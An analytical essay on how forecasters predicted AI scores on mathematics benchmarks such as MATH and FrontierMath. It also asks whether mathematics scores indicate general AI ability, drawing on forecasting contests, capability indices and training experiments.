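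$$\frac{1.5}{\log_{10} 15} \approx 1.28$$

points per tenfold increase. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, and therefore about 26 tenfold increases, which turn 1.5 billion parameters into roughly $10^{35}$.

The line predicted the effect of size alone fairly well. Extended to 540 billion parameters, it gives about 10%, and PaLM, the model Minerva was built on, scored 8.8% at that size. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 had trained on MATH problems and PaLM had not. The assumption that developers would change only the size was wrong, since Minerva also had extra training on mathematical text.

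Hendrycks and colleagues had stated that condition, and they had evidence that training data could substitute for model size. Their smallest GPT-2 model, trained on millions of exercises, scored slightly higher than a GPT-3 model that had 130 times as many parameters but lacked that training. Still, a score of 40% seemed remote in 2021. One of their GPT-2 models reached only about 40% even when given the entire worked solution up to the final answer.

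### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, paid for forecasts of the best score on each of four benchmarks. It used Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. Forecasters had to give a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, so the group could check their stated uncertainty as well as their best guesses.

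| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Models improved more slowly than forecast only on the robustness test, which worried Steinhardt because he regards robustness as a matter of safety.

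Google published Minerva's 50.3% on the day the question closed, apparently by coincidence. If the paper had come out a day later, the record would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The 2022 result alone is therefore a poor measure of forecast error. The later years are more informative, because those forecasts would still have been wrong if results had come out a few days or even months later.

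| Date | Forecast in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

Steinhardt had thought the forecasters too optimistic. Their prediction of more than 50% by 2025 surprised him, and he wasn't sure his own range would have included it. He believed most machine learning researchers expected less progress than he did, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But he had only informal impressions of his colleagues' views, since hardly anyone else had recorded a numerical forecast. He discussed what people should and shouldn't conclude from the forecasting error in a talk the following year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising* (Steinhardt, 2022).

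### Whether better forecasters would have seen it coming

One possible explanation is that the forecasters didn't try very hard. Each benchmark had 60 to 70 participants and a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, so the stated intervals may have been narrower than the forecasters' real uncertainty.

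Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about the interface at the time and had expected even less progress on MATH than the crowd did. He later estimated a 40% chance that wider settings would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, and a 90% chance that the MATH result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026. Its members put the chance of a score above 50.3% at only about one in four. By January 2026, the leading models scored about 96% on a 500-problem sample. Low pay and a restrictive interface can't explain this error, because the group was paid for the forecast and used software that allowed any distribution.

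A better objection is that the forecasters ignored how other benchmarks had behaved. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. When the contest opened, only a few models had attempted MATH, none of them with written-out steps and voting. A low score from so few attempts is weak evidence of how the next attempt will do. The reader thought that even a MATH score of 80% should have been given more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

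It is less clear how to turn such precedents into numerical forecasts. *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* models how much each new record improves on the last. It starts with video games, where players have set many records in the same event and the improvements shrink in a regular way. There was too little data to establish the same pattern for machine learning benchmarks, but the model still did better than assuming no further change.

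### A forecast with its reasons

After the miss, Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023. His *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) describes the reasoning, including a one-hour exercise in which he and his research group estimated MATH scores in several ways.

One forecaster calculated that the record score had risen by 2.9 points a month. Another year at that rate would have taken it from 50.3% to 85.1%. On other benchmarks, a huge early gain had usually been followed by slower ones, so he assumed 60% of the earlier rate and forecast 71%.

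The group also listed possible improvements to Minerva. The most promising was to choose better among its attempts. Perfect selection would add about 25 points to the majority-vote score, judging by the 62-billion-parameter version's pass@256 score. More training data, better prompts and a better-trained base model could each add a few points. Steinhardt's middle estimate of the combined gain was 21 points, which again leads to 71%.

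All this assumed that somebody would do the work. Steinhardt counted six record-setting language model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random times, the chance of a year without one is

$$e^{-1.7} \approx 18\%.$$

For major papers aimed at mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gave a 33% chance of none in a year. He combined the two probabilities into a 12% chance of no significant progress. This is twice what multiplying them would give, because a year without one kind of advance would probably lack the other too, and because developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

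Steinhardt's final median was 73%, after he adjusted it slightly towards the 74% forecast on the site Metaculus. Hypermind's forecasters predicted 64.1%. The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. His reasoning was less accurate than his forecast. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data, and that a new record-holder could be worse than Minerva in some respects. GPT-4, which set the record, had much less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva.

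The official result of 69.6% came from a majority vote. GPT-4 reached 78.2% with a trained judge, but that score didn't count under the rules because the judge had learned from MATH test problems. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* lists a median forecast of 76.3% and an upper quartile of 79.5%. The median was slightly too high compared with the official result, but would have been slightly too low if 78.2% had counted.

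### Experts, superforecasters and an olympiad gold medal

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on the topics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding forecasting record on other questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what later happened in AI.

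| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic about AI, and the superforecasters more so, partly because some of them had not seen recent results. In their first round of forecasts for MATH in 2024, made around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts in the second round.

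All four outcomes resulted from better language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be. The same participants also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply skeptical of new technology. Across all 38 questions with known results, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple program that extended the existing trend.

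Other forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal level at the olympiad. After Minerva's result, the typical Metaculus forecast for an AI gold medal reportedly moved from ten years away to seven. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores three years later.

In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the record at the start of 2025. The community forecast on the page is 95% and the result is 94.8%, but this is little evidence of foresight, because users could revise their forecasts until the question closed and OpenAI had reported o1's 94.8% in 2024. Forecasts from July 2022 are a fairer test. Metaculus users then expected 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025, and the second figure was at least seven points too low.

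### FrontierMath at the end of 2025

The forecast of a mathematics score that looks most accurate comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. The median respondent expected the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year to be 40%, and it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

The combined forecast came close because two groups erred in opposite directions. The survey was open when OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% in December 2024. People who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast of roughly 10%, about 30 points below the eventual result. As *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes, o3 passed that forecast before 2025 began. Those who answered afterwards gave a median about 10 points too high. The combined figure therefore depends on how many people answered before and after the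 announcement.

The respondents were also atypical. AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of all respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. But that half was no more accurate on the survey's benchmark questions than the rest.

Respondents could add an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For FrontierMath, 76.5% of the 132 valid intervals contained it. This is weak evidence of good calibration because all 132 intervals concern the same number. If the best score had been 60%, far fewer of the same intervals would have contained it.

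Epoch AI's writer had expected the score to be well above 50% and thought 75% was a reasonable guess. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a model that could solve both kinds would score 75%. He later concluded that he had relied too much on these difficulty levels and on o3's jump in score.

He wrote this before Epoch AI found out how many of the problems were faulty. A score of 40.7% is about 118 problems, or 71% of the roughly 166 that were probably sound. The true share of sound problems solved is probably lower, because some of the 118 may have been faulty, but his forecast may have described the models' ability better than it predicted their score.

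### Do forecasts still come out too low?

The table collects the forecasts that have both a known date and a result.

| Forecast | Target | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 73% | 69.6% |
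| Metaculus, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 74% | 69.6% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | MATH, June 2025 | 88% | at least 94.8% |
| Survey, before o3 | FrontierMath, December 2025 | about 10% | 40.7% |
| Survey, after o3 | FrontierMath, December 2025 | about 50% | 40.7% |

The large misses were all too low, and all came from people who had only seen scores below 10%. Forecasts a year ahead, by people who had just watched a record jump, have been roughly right or a little too high. So forecasters seem to underestimate scores mostly on new and very hard tests. The evidence is thin, though, because these eight forecasts cover only two benchmarks and four results.

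The AI Digest survey's forecasts for other benchmarks were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Respondents expected 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the result was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, they expected 88%, but the best model reached 80.9%.

Early signs for 2026 suggest forecasts were too low again. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster looks back at predictions from mid-January. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks that models can complete already looked too conservative. Another prediction was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. The forecaster first thought the summer's results had refuted it, but then found it more ambiguous.

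FrontierMath is a poor test of the 2026 forecasts. One published prediction for the end of the year was about 80% on Tiers 1 to 3, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June. But the prediction predates the corrected version used to test Fable 5, and errors in the original problems may have made 80% unattainable.

### Why percentages are hard to extrapolate

Even if models improve at a steady rate, their scores on a benchmark will not rise steadily, because scores change little when nearly all of the problems are too hard or nearly all are easy.

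The Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing models, deals with this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it as a basket of more than 40 benchmarks. The model behind it predicts a score $p$ from a model's ability $C$, the benchmark's difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

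This is the logistic curve, on which the score is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The slope is low if the problems vary widely in difficulty and high if they are about equally hard, because models then become able to solve most of them at around the same time.

The table shows the scores of a model series that gains one unit of ability every year. The last column assumes that only 60% of the reference answers are correct and that models never match a wrong one.

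| Year | $C - D$ | Slope 1 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1, 60% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 18% | 3% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 27% | 7% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 38% | 16% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 62% | 44% |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 73% | 53% |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 82% | 57% |

A forecaster who extends a straight line from scores of 5% and 12% expects 19% and 26% in the next two years, but the actual scores are 27% and 50%. Extending a line from 50% and 73% gives 96%, but the actual score is 88%. Straight-line forecasts are therefore too low while a test is new and too high once it is half solved. The last column would mislead even a forecaster who knows about the curve, because progress seems to stall at around 55% while the models keep improving just as fast.

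The choice of curve also changes the estimate in the MATH paper. If a tenfold increase in parameters adds a fixed amount of ability rather than a fixed number of points, the same two GPT-2 scores imply that 40% takes about $10^{19}$ parameters. This is still impossibly large, but it is smaller than the paper's estimate by a factor of $10^{16}$, and the two scores alone are not enough to choose between the curves.

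A forecaster who knows the right kind of curve must still estimate its slope and midpoint from the first few scores. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the early record scores were 3 and then 6 of 48 problems. On the logistic scale with slope 1, that is a gain of 0.76 units with a standard error of about 0.74, so the data are consistent with both rapid progress and none.

Nor is progress in ability steady. The next table converts the MATH record into the same units.

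| Period | Gain per year, in points | Gain per year, in units of ability |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 to June 2022 | 33 | 2.0 |
| June 2022 to June 2023 | 19 | 0.8 |
| June 2023 to end of 2024 | 17 | 1.4 |

Progress slowed throughout when measured in percentage points, but when measured in units of ability, it slowed and then sped up when reasoning models arrived. Anyone who expected the 2023 slowdown to continue would have been wrong.

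### New methods, cheaper attempts and moving targets

The jump from 6.9% to 50.3% was also much faster than a steady climb along a logistic curve. It took sixteen months, but at one unit a year it would have taken over two and a half years. Most of the gain came from new methods, which a curve fitted to GPT-2's scores could not have predicted. Of the 2.6 units between the 2021 record and Minerva's, the step from PaLM to Minerva accounts for about 1.7 and the majority vote for 0.7.

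Price also affects the records set by voting. A vote over 64 attempts costs about 64 times as much as one attempt, so few people can afford it with an expensive model. But the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. In MathArena's 2025 contests, Grok 4 cost about 42 times as much to run as Grok 4 Fast, which did about as well. A forecaster therefore has to predict how many attempts a developer will pay for as well as how good each one will be.

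Developers also choose which tests to work on. Some respondents in the AI Digest survey expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies put it at the top of their announcements and employ people to raise the score. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, since these might attract scrutiny of their models' hacking abilities. Epoch AI considers this belief one reason the Cybench forecasts were too low. Steinhardt's 12% chance of a year without significant progress on MATH largely reflected the possibility that nobody would make the effort.

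Finally, the test can change between the forecast and the result. The survey gave respondents OpenAI's figure of about 25% for o3 as the starting point for FrontierMath, but the outcome depended on Epoch AI's measurements, in which o3's best score was 18.7%. Most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use in the same survey, changed in July 2025, and about a tenth of them rely on live web pages. OSWorld's result for the year rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had published its comparison with the forecasts.

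## What a mathematics score says about general ability

Many people follow mathematics scores mainly for what they might indicate about AI in general. The argument is that solving hard problems takes good reasoning, that good reasoning carries over to other work, and that rising scores therefore show how soon general AI will arrive. Something like this is true of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in a set of such tests. Language models develop very differently from people, so the pattern may not hold for them, or may have another cause.

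### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI compared how at least 15 benchmarks rank models, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model's mathematics ranking is therefore a fairly good guide to its coding ranking.

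Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captures about half of the variation, much as a similar sum does for people's test scores. The weights are positive and fairly similar, including 0.28 for a mock AIME, 0.25 for FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair.

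Mathematics scores also rose before models became useful in mathematics. The best models were close to the ceiling on AIME by the spring of 2026, and the use of AI in mathematics preprints then grew quickly. This is the best argument for inferring general ability from a mathematics score, and it is a reasonable one.

But much of the agreement between tests comes from the calendar. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Suppose that three models appear every year for three years and that each year's models beat all older ones at everything. Suppose also that, within each year, the best model at mathematics is the worst at software and the worst at mathematics is the best at software. The differences between a model's two ranks are then −2, 0 and 2 in each year, and their squares add up to 24 over the three years. For nine models the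 rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 24}{9 \cdot 80} = 0.8.$$

The correlation is high even though, among models of the same year, those better at one skill are always worse at the other. Real models surely don't show such an extreme trade-off, but a correlation of 0.68 across several years of releases is weak evidence that skill in mathematics leads to other skills.

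The weighted sum has a similar weakness. Most models haven't taken most tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. This is sensible, but it probably makes the scores look more uniform than they are. Other analyses have reached different results. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, in 2023 Ilic found one general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

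Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. General ability can be inferred from a mathematics score only in the deep world, because in the contingent world the score reflects work on mathematics specifically.

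Burnham finds what he calls weak evidence for the contingent world in what remains after he removes the general component. The next component separates tests of office tasks and computer use from tests of vision and hard mathematics. Claude models score high on it and GPT-5 scores low, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding and on agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. The component is borderline significant.

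### Mathematics and software, measured separately

The Epoch Capabilities Index also has separate versions for mathematics and software, which Epoch AI explains in *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty as estimated for the general index, then re-estimates each model's ability using only its scores in one field. A model with a higher mathematics index than general index does better at mathematics than its other results would suggest.

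In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a general index of 166, the highest so far, and a record 170 for mathematics. Astra scored 164 on software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although Fable's general index was two points lower than Astra's. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in earlier Claude models, most of which were better at software than their general index implied and worse at mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was one point or less for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

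These gaps are small compared with the overall rise. The highest score on the general index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gaps can be roughly converted into time.

| Difference | Points | Equivalent at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 over Astra, software | 3 | 11 weeks |
| Astra's mathematics over its software | 6 | 5 months |
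| Astra over o1-mini of September 2024, general index | 29 | 2 years |

The smallest gap may not be real, because the 90% intervals for recent leading models extend about 3 points to either side on the general index. An index based on fewer tests is probably less precise, and Epoch AI calculates one from as few as two benchmarks. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, and Artificial Analysis (2026) also ranks it first on Terminal-Bench v4.0, a test of command-line work. The leading model on software therefore depends on which tests are used.

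The indices in the table can't show whether mathematics and software have advanced together, or whether the leading models have stayed within a few months of each other in the two fields, because Epoch AI scales the indices so that every field rises at the same overall pace as the general index. If models had improved twice as fast at mathematics as at software since 2023, the scaling would hide it. The indices can show only differences between models, such as one developer's unusual strength in one field. The scale also compares models with each other and not with people, so a mathematics index of 170 and a software index of 164 don't mean that Astra is closer to human experts in mathematics than in software.

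### Training on mathematics alone

A more direct test is to train a model only on mathematics and see what else improves. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. They trained two versions on the same 47,000 problems. One learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

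They then tested both versions on mathematics, on other tasks that call for reasoning, and on tasks that need little of it.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science questions | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA, healthcare exams | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
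| ACPBench, planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval, spotting made-up content | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The version trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test. The version trained by imitation improved in mathematics, science and planning but got worse on the other six tests. Huan and colleagues conclude that gains in mathematics can transfer, and that whether they do depends largely on the training method.

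The size of the transfer is harder to judge from these figures. The largest gain outside mathematics is in planning, but before training the model scored 10.7% on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than random guessing even with nine options. It probably often failed to give an answer that the marking program could read, and training on any problems with a fixed answer format might have fixed that.

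This one test also dominates the study's own measure of transfer. Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index takes the relative gain on each test, averages these gains within each group of tests, and divides:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain outside mathematics}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

The version trained with reinforcement learning had an average relative gain of 176% in mathematics. On the four other reasoning tests, it gained 511% in planning and 35%, 37% and 7% in the rest, an average of 148%. The index, which expresses the second average as a percentage of the first, is therefore about 84 (the study gives 79.6). Without the planning test, the average gain on the other reasoning tests drops to 26% and the index to 15. For the version trained by imitation, the average gain on those tests without planning is close to zero.

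The index also rises when a model learns little mathematics, because the formula divides by the gain in mathematics. Another version, trained on shorter solutions, gained less than five points in mathematics yet has an index of 741.5. The individual scores are a better guide. After reinforcement learning, they rose clearly in science and programming and slightly on the healthcare exams. This is real transfer, but much less than the index suggests.

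Some of the losses after imitation training may also be formatting failures. HaluEval tests whether a model can identify made-up content, and random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% therefore suggests that the model usually gave no readable verdict, perhaps because it was still reasoning when the scoring program tried to extract its answer. When Huan and colleagues requested a resignation email, the version trained by imitation produced a series of second thoughts, with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively". A user would find this model worse, but it may not have lost any knowledge.

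Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves a model from its starting point, and they measured much larger shifts after imitation. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was also fifty times higher for imitation. These rates may be normal for each method, but the experiment doesn't isolate imitation itself as the cause of the damage. It also doesn't show how much of the transfer came from rewarding correct mathematics. A third version trained on random rewards, as in the Qwen2.5 experiments, would be a useful control.

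Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and write that most of those that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains. Their main table supports a narrower claim, that most models fail to transfer their gains to tasks that need little reasoning. Ten of the table's 15 models got worse on those tasks, but 14 improved on other reasoning tasks. The ten include all nine models trained by imitation. This comparison between imitation and reinforcement is less fair than the experiment, because seven of the nine started from models already trained as assistants, which had more to lose, while all the models trained by reinforcement started from models without that training.

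The result gives mild support to reading a mathematics score as a sign of general ability, since practice in mathematics can improve a model's answers in science and programming. But the experiment only covered models with at most 32 billion parameters, and it doesn't show what would happen if a leading developer trained a much larger model mainly on mathematics.

### Why mathematics may run ahead

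Even if some skill at mathematics transfers to other tasks, there are reasons to expect models to be better at mathematics than at most other things. The most important is that a computer can mark the answers. A developer with a million problems and their answers can run reinforcement learning continuously without paying anyone to read the output. Legal advice has no stored answer to check against, and an expert might need an hour to judge one memo.

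A contest mathematics problem also includes everything the solver needs and specifies exactly what to find, but in most jobs much of the work is figuring out what the client wants, which facts matter and when to stop.

A recent software test suggests that a complete description of a task helps models a lot. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the research organisation METR, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. It gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run as often as it likes, so it can check any detail of the expected behaviour. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, said in May 2026 that models could rebuild a program with about 16,000 lines of code. He guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, though nobody had timed one. The models had made substantial progress on programs of around 100,000 lines but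 hadn't finished them.

Like mathematics problems, MirrorCode's software tasks have the advantages of a complete description and an automatic check. Models may therefore be good at well-defined, checkable tasks in general, with mathematics as the purest example. If so, agreement between mathematics and software scores is poor evidence of how well models do work that has neither feature.

Developers also choose which abilities to improve, and they are drawn to mathematics because it has well-known tests, a long tradition of prizes and results that make news. The early Claude models were better at software than at mathematics because their developer had different priorities.

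### The step without evidence

Inferring general ability from a mathematics score takes several steps. The first is to assume that a model that solves a benchmark's problems can also solve similar ones, which fresh contests and rewritten problems can test. The next steps extend the inference to mathematical reasoning as a whole, then to reasoning in general, and finally to useful work.

Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to. 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Fewer than a tenth used complete tasks from real work. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the articles. Across all subjects, nearly half of the definitions were of concepts whose meaning is contested.

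Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. But its developers also describe it as a probe of informal reasoning, and they say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much each skill contributes and explaining how school problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly. Without that work, a rise from 55% to 95% could reflect better reading, better logic or fewer arithmetic mistakes, and each of these would help with quite different tasks.

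Psychologists have a standard way to check whether tests measure a particular ability, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to language models. If MATH, AIME and FrontierMath all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate strongly with one another (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI's correlations support convergent validity, at 0.79 for tests of the same kind. The evidence for discriminant validity is weaker, because tests of different kinds still correlate at 0.68.

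This result complicates both sides of the argument. If mathematics tests measured a purely mathematical skill, their scores would be little evidence of ability in anything else. If they mostly measure what every benchmark measures, their scores are some evidence of general ability, but no more than a cheaper test of another subject would provide. Either way, the scores don't cover abilities that no common benchmark tests.

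Burnham makes a similar point about GPQA, which people often describe as a test of PhD-level science. In Epoch AI's podcast, he says he is fairly sure that models with high scores can answer other questions of the same kind. But answering such questions isn't the same as doing the research for a PhD, which includes choosing what to study and finding out that an experiment has failed.

### Measurements of work

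Benchmark scores can be high while the benefit to users is small or negative. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer. Afterwards, they still believed it had shortened the work by 20%.

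The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could score above 90% on MATH-500, so a model could be near the ceiling on competition mathematics and still slow down an expert. The trial had only sixteen developers, who knew their projects unusually well, and the models they used are far behind those of 2026. It is good evidence that a high score doesn't guarantee usefulness, but it doesn't show how useful current models are. Adamczewski guessed in May 2026 that AI made his own work about twice as fast, but he cited METR's research as a reason to distrust such guesses.

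Simulated work is easier to repeat with each new model. Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Briefcase, in which models handle office projects designed to last several weeks, with linked tasks and thousands of files. Astra gained about 90 points over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an Elo scale, a rating system that comes from chess. With the usual formula, the better model should win a direct comparison

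$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-90/400}} \approx 63\%$$

of the time. Astra's analysis improved, but its presentation got worse, and Sol still led all models on that. Over the same step, the number of FrontierMath Tier 4 problems that OpenAI's best model failed to solve fell from seven to one. The two gains are on different scales, so they can't be compared in size, but the mathematics score gave no hint that the new model would present its work less well.

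Another of the company's tests measures how often a model gives a wrong answer to a factual question when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Sol did so 92% of the time and Astra 51%, although both could solve most of the research-level problems in FrontierMath. Astra improved on Sol in both tests, as one would expect if a general ability were rising, but the mathematics score was still a very poor guide to how far either model's factual answers could be trusted.

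### A later date for general AI

On Metaculus, the forecast arrival of general AI moved later as mathematics scores rose, the opposite of what should happen if those scores showed how close general AI is. In August 2025 the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was April 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. Between those dates, the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from about 6% to 88%, partly because of corrected answers, and the best general index in Epoch AI's table rose from 150 to 162.

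The median moved back by 16 months in 11 months, so the median wait grew from 20 months to 25. Part of this shift could have happened without bad news. If forecasters think the chance of arrival is the same every month, each month without such a system leaves the median wait at 20 months and pushes the date back by one month. By July 2026 the median would have reached March 2028, which accounts for 11 of the 16 months. Forecasters who expect progress to speed up would push the date back by less, so the remaining five months are a low estimate of how much more pessimistic they became.

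Forecasters may be right to discount the scores. The Metaculus question requires one system to meet four conditions: pass a demanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn to explore an old video game within a limited amount of play. Only one condition concerns mathematics, and it is much easier than the AIME. Once models can do school mathematics, progress on research problems brings them closer to meeting the other three conditions only if they also improve in other areas. The question also limits how many SAT papers the system may have seen in training, so a capable model could fail because it had seen too many.

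The other reading is that forecasters have underreacted. Their 2021 forecasts badly underestimated progress on MATH, and by spring 2026 some predictions for that year already looked too low. They may have dismissed each test as a poor one once AI did well on it. But forecasters should change their forecasts only when events differ from what they expected. The FrontierMath result for the end of 2025 was almost exactly what AI Digest's respondents had predicted, so it gave them no reason to bring their dates forward. The much faster gains of 2026 did give them a reason, unless they believed those gains were specific to mathematics.

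For this question, discounting seems the better explanation, because mathematics was no longer the obstacle. That doesn't mean forecasters are right about general AI more broadly, because their median depends both on their views on ability and on whether they expect anyone to run a Turing test and a video-game trial under the stated rules.

### Evidence that would support the inference

The most convincing evidence would be a successful prediction. Researchers could take a dozen models released within a few months of each other, so that a general improvement over time couldn't explain the result, and use their mathematics scores to predict how much each would speed up real work. They could then measure the speedup by random assignment, as METR did in software, and include law firms and laboratories too. Mathematics scores would deserve special attention if they predicted the speedup better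 than a general knowledge test did, but they would add nothing if they predicted it no better than the models' release dates.

Training experiments could show whether training on mathematics causes the other gains. They would need larger models than Huan and colleagues used, a version trained on random rewards, and tests that distinguish unreadable answers from wrong ones. Probably only the large developers can afford this, and they have little reason to train an expensive model on mathematics alone.

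Burnham suggests looking for an unusual ability that developers haven't trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, from July 2026, may measure such an ability. It uses a complex board game to test whether models get better with experience, and the first results suggest that they struggle to. Burnham's check would be whether the models that are best at mathematics also learn the game fastest. Low scores alone aren't evidence for the contingent world, since a test can be hard and still rank models in the usual order.

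Even with all of this, predicting when general AI will arrive would require knowing which mathematics score corresponds to which level of general ability, and that relation would have to hold for systems better than any that exist. Most tests with stored answers can't help establish it, because the best models already score close to the maximum.
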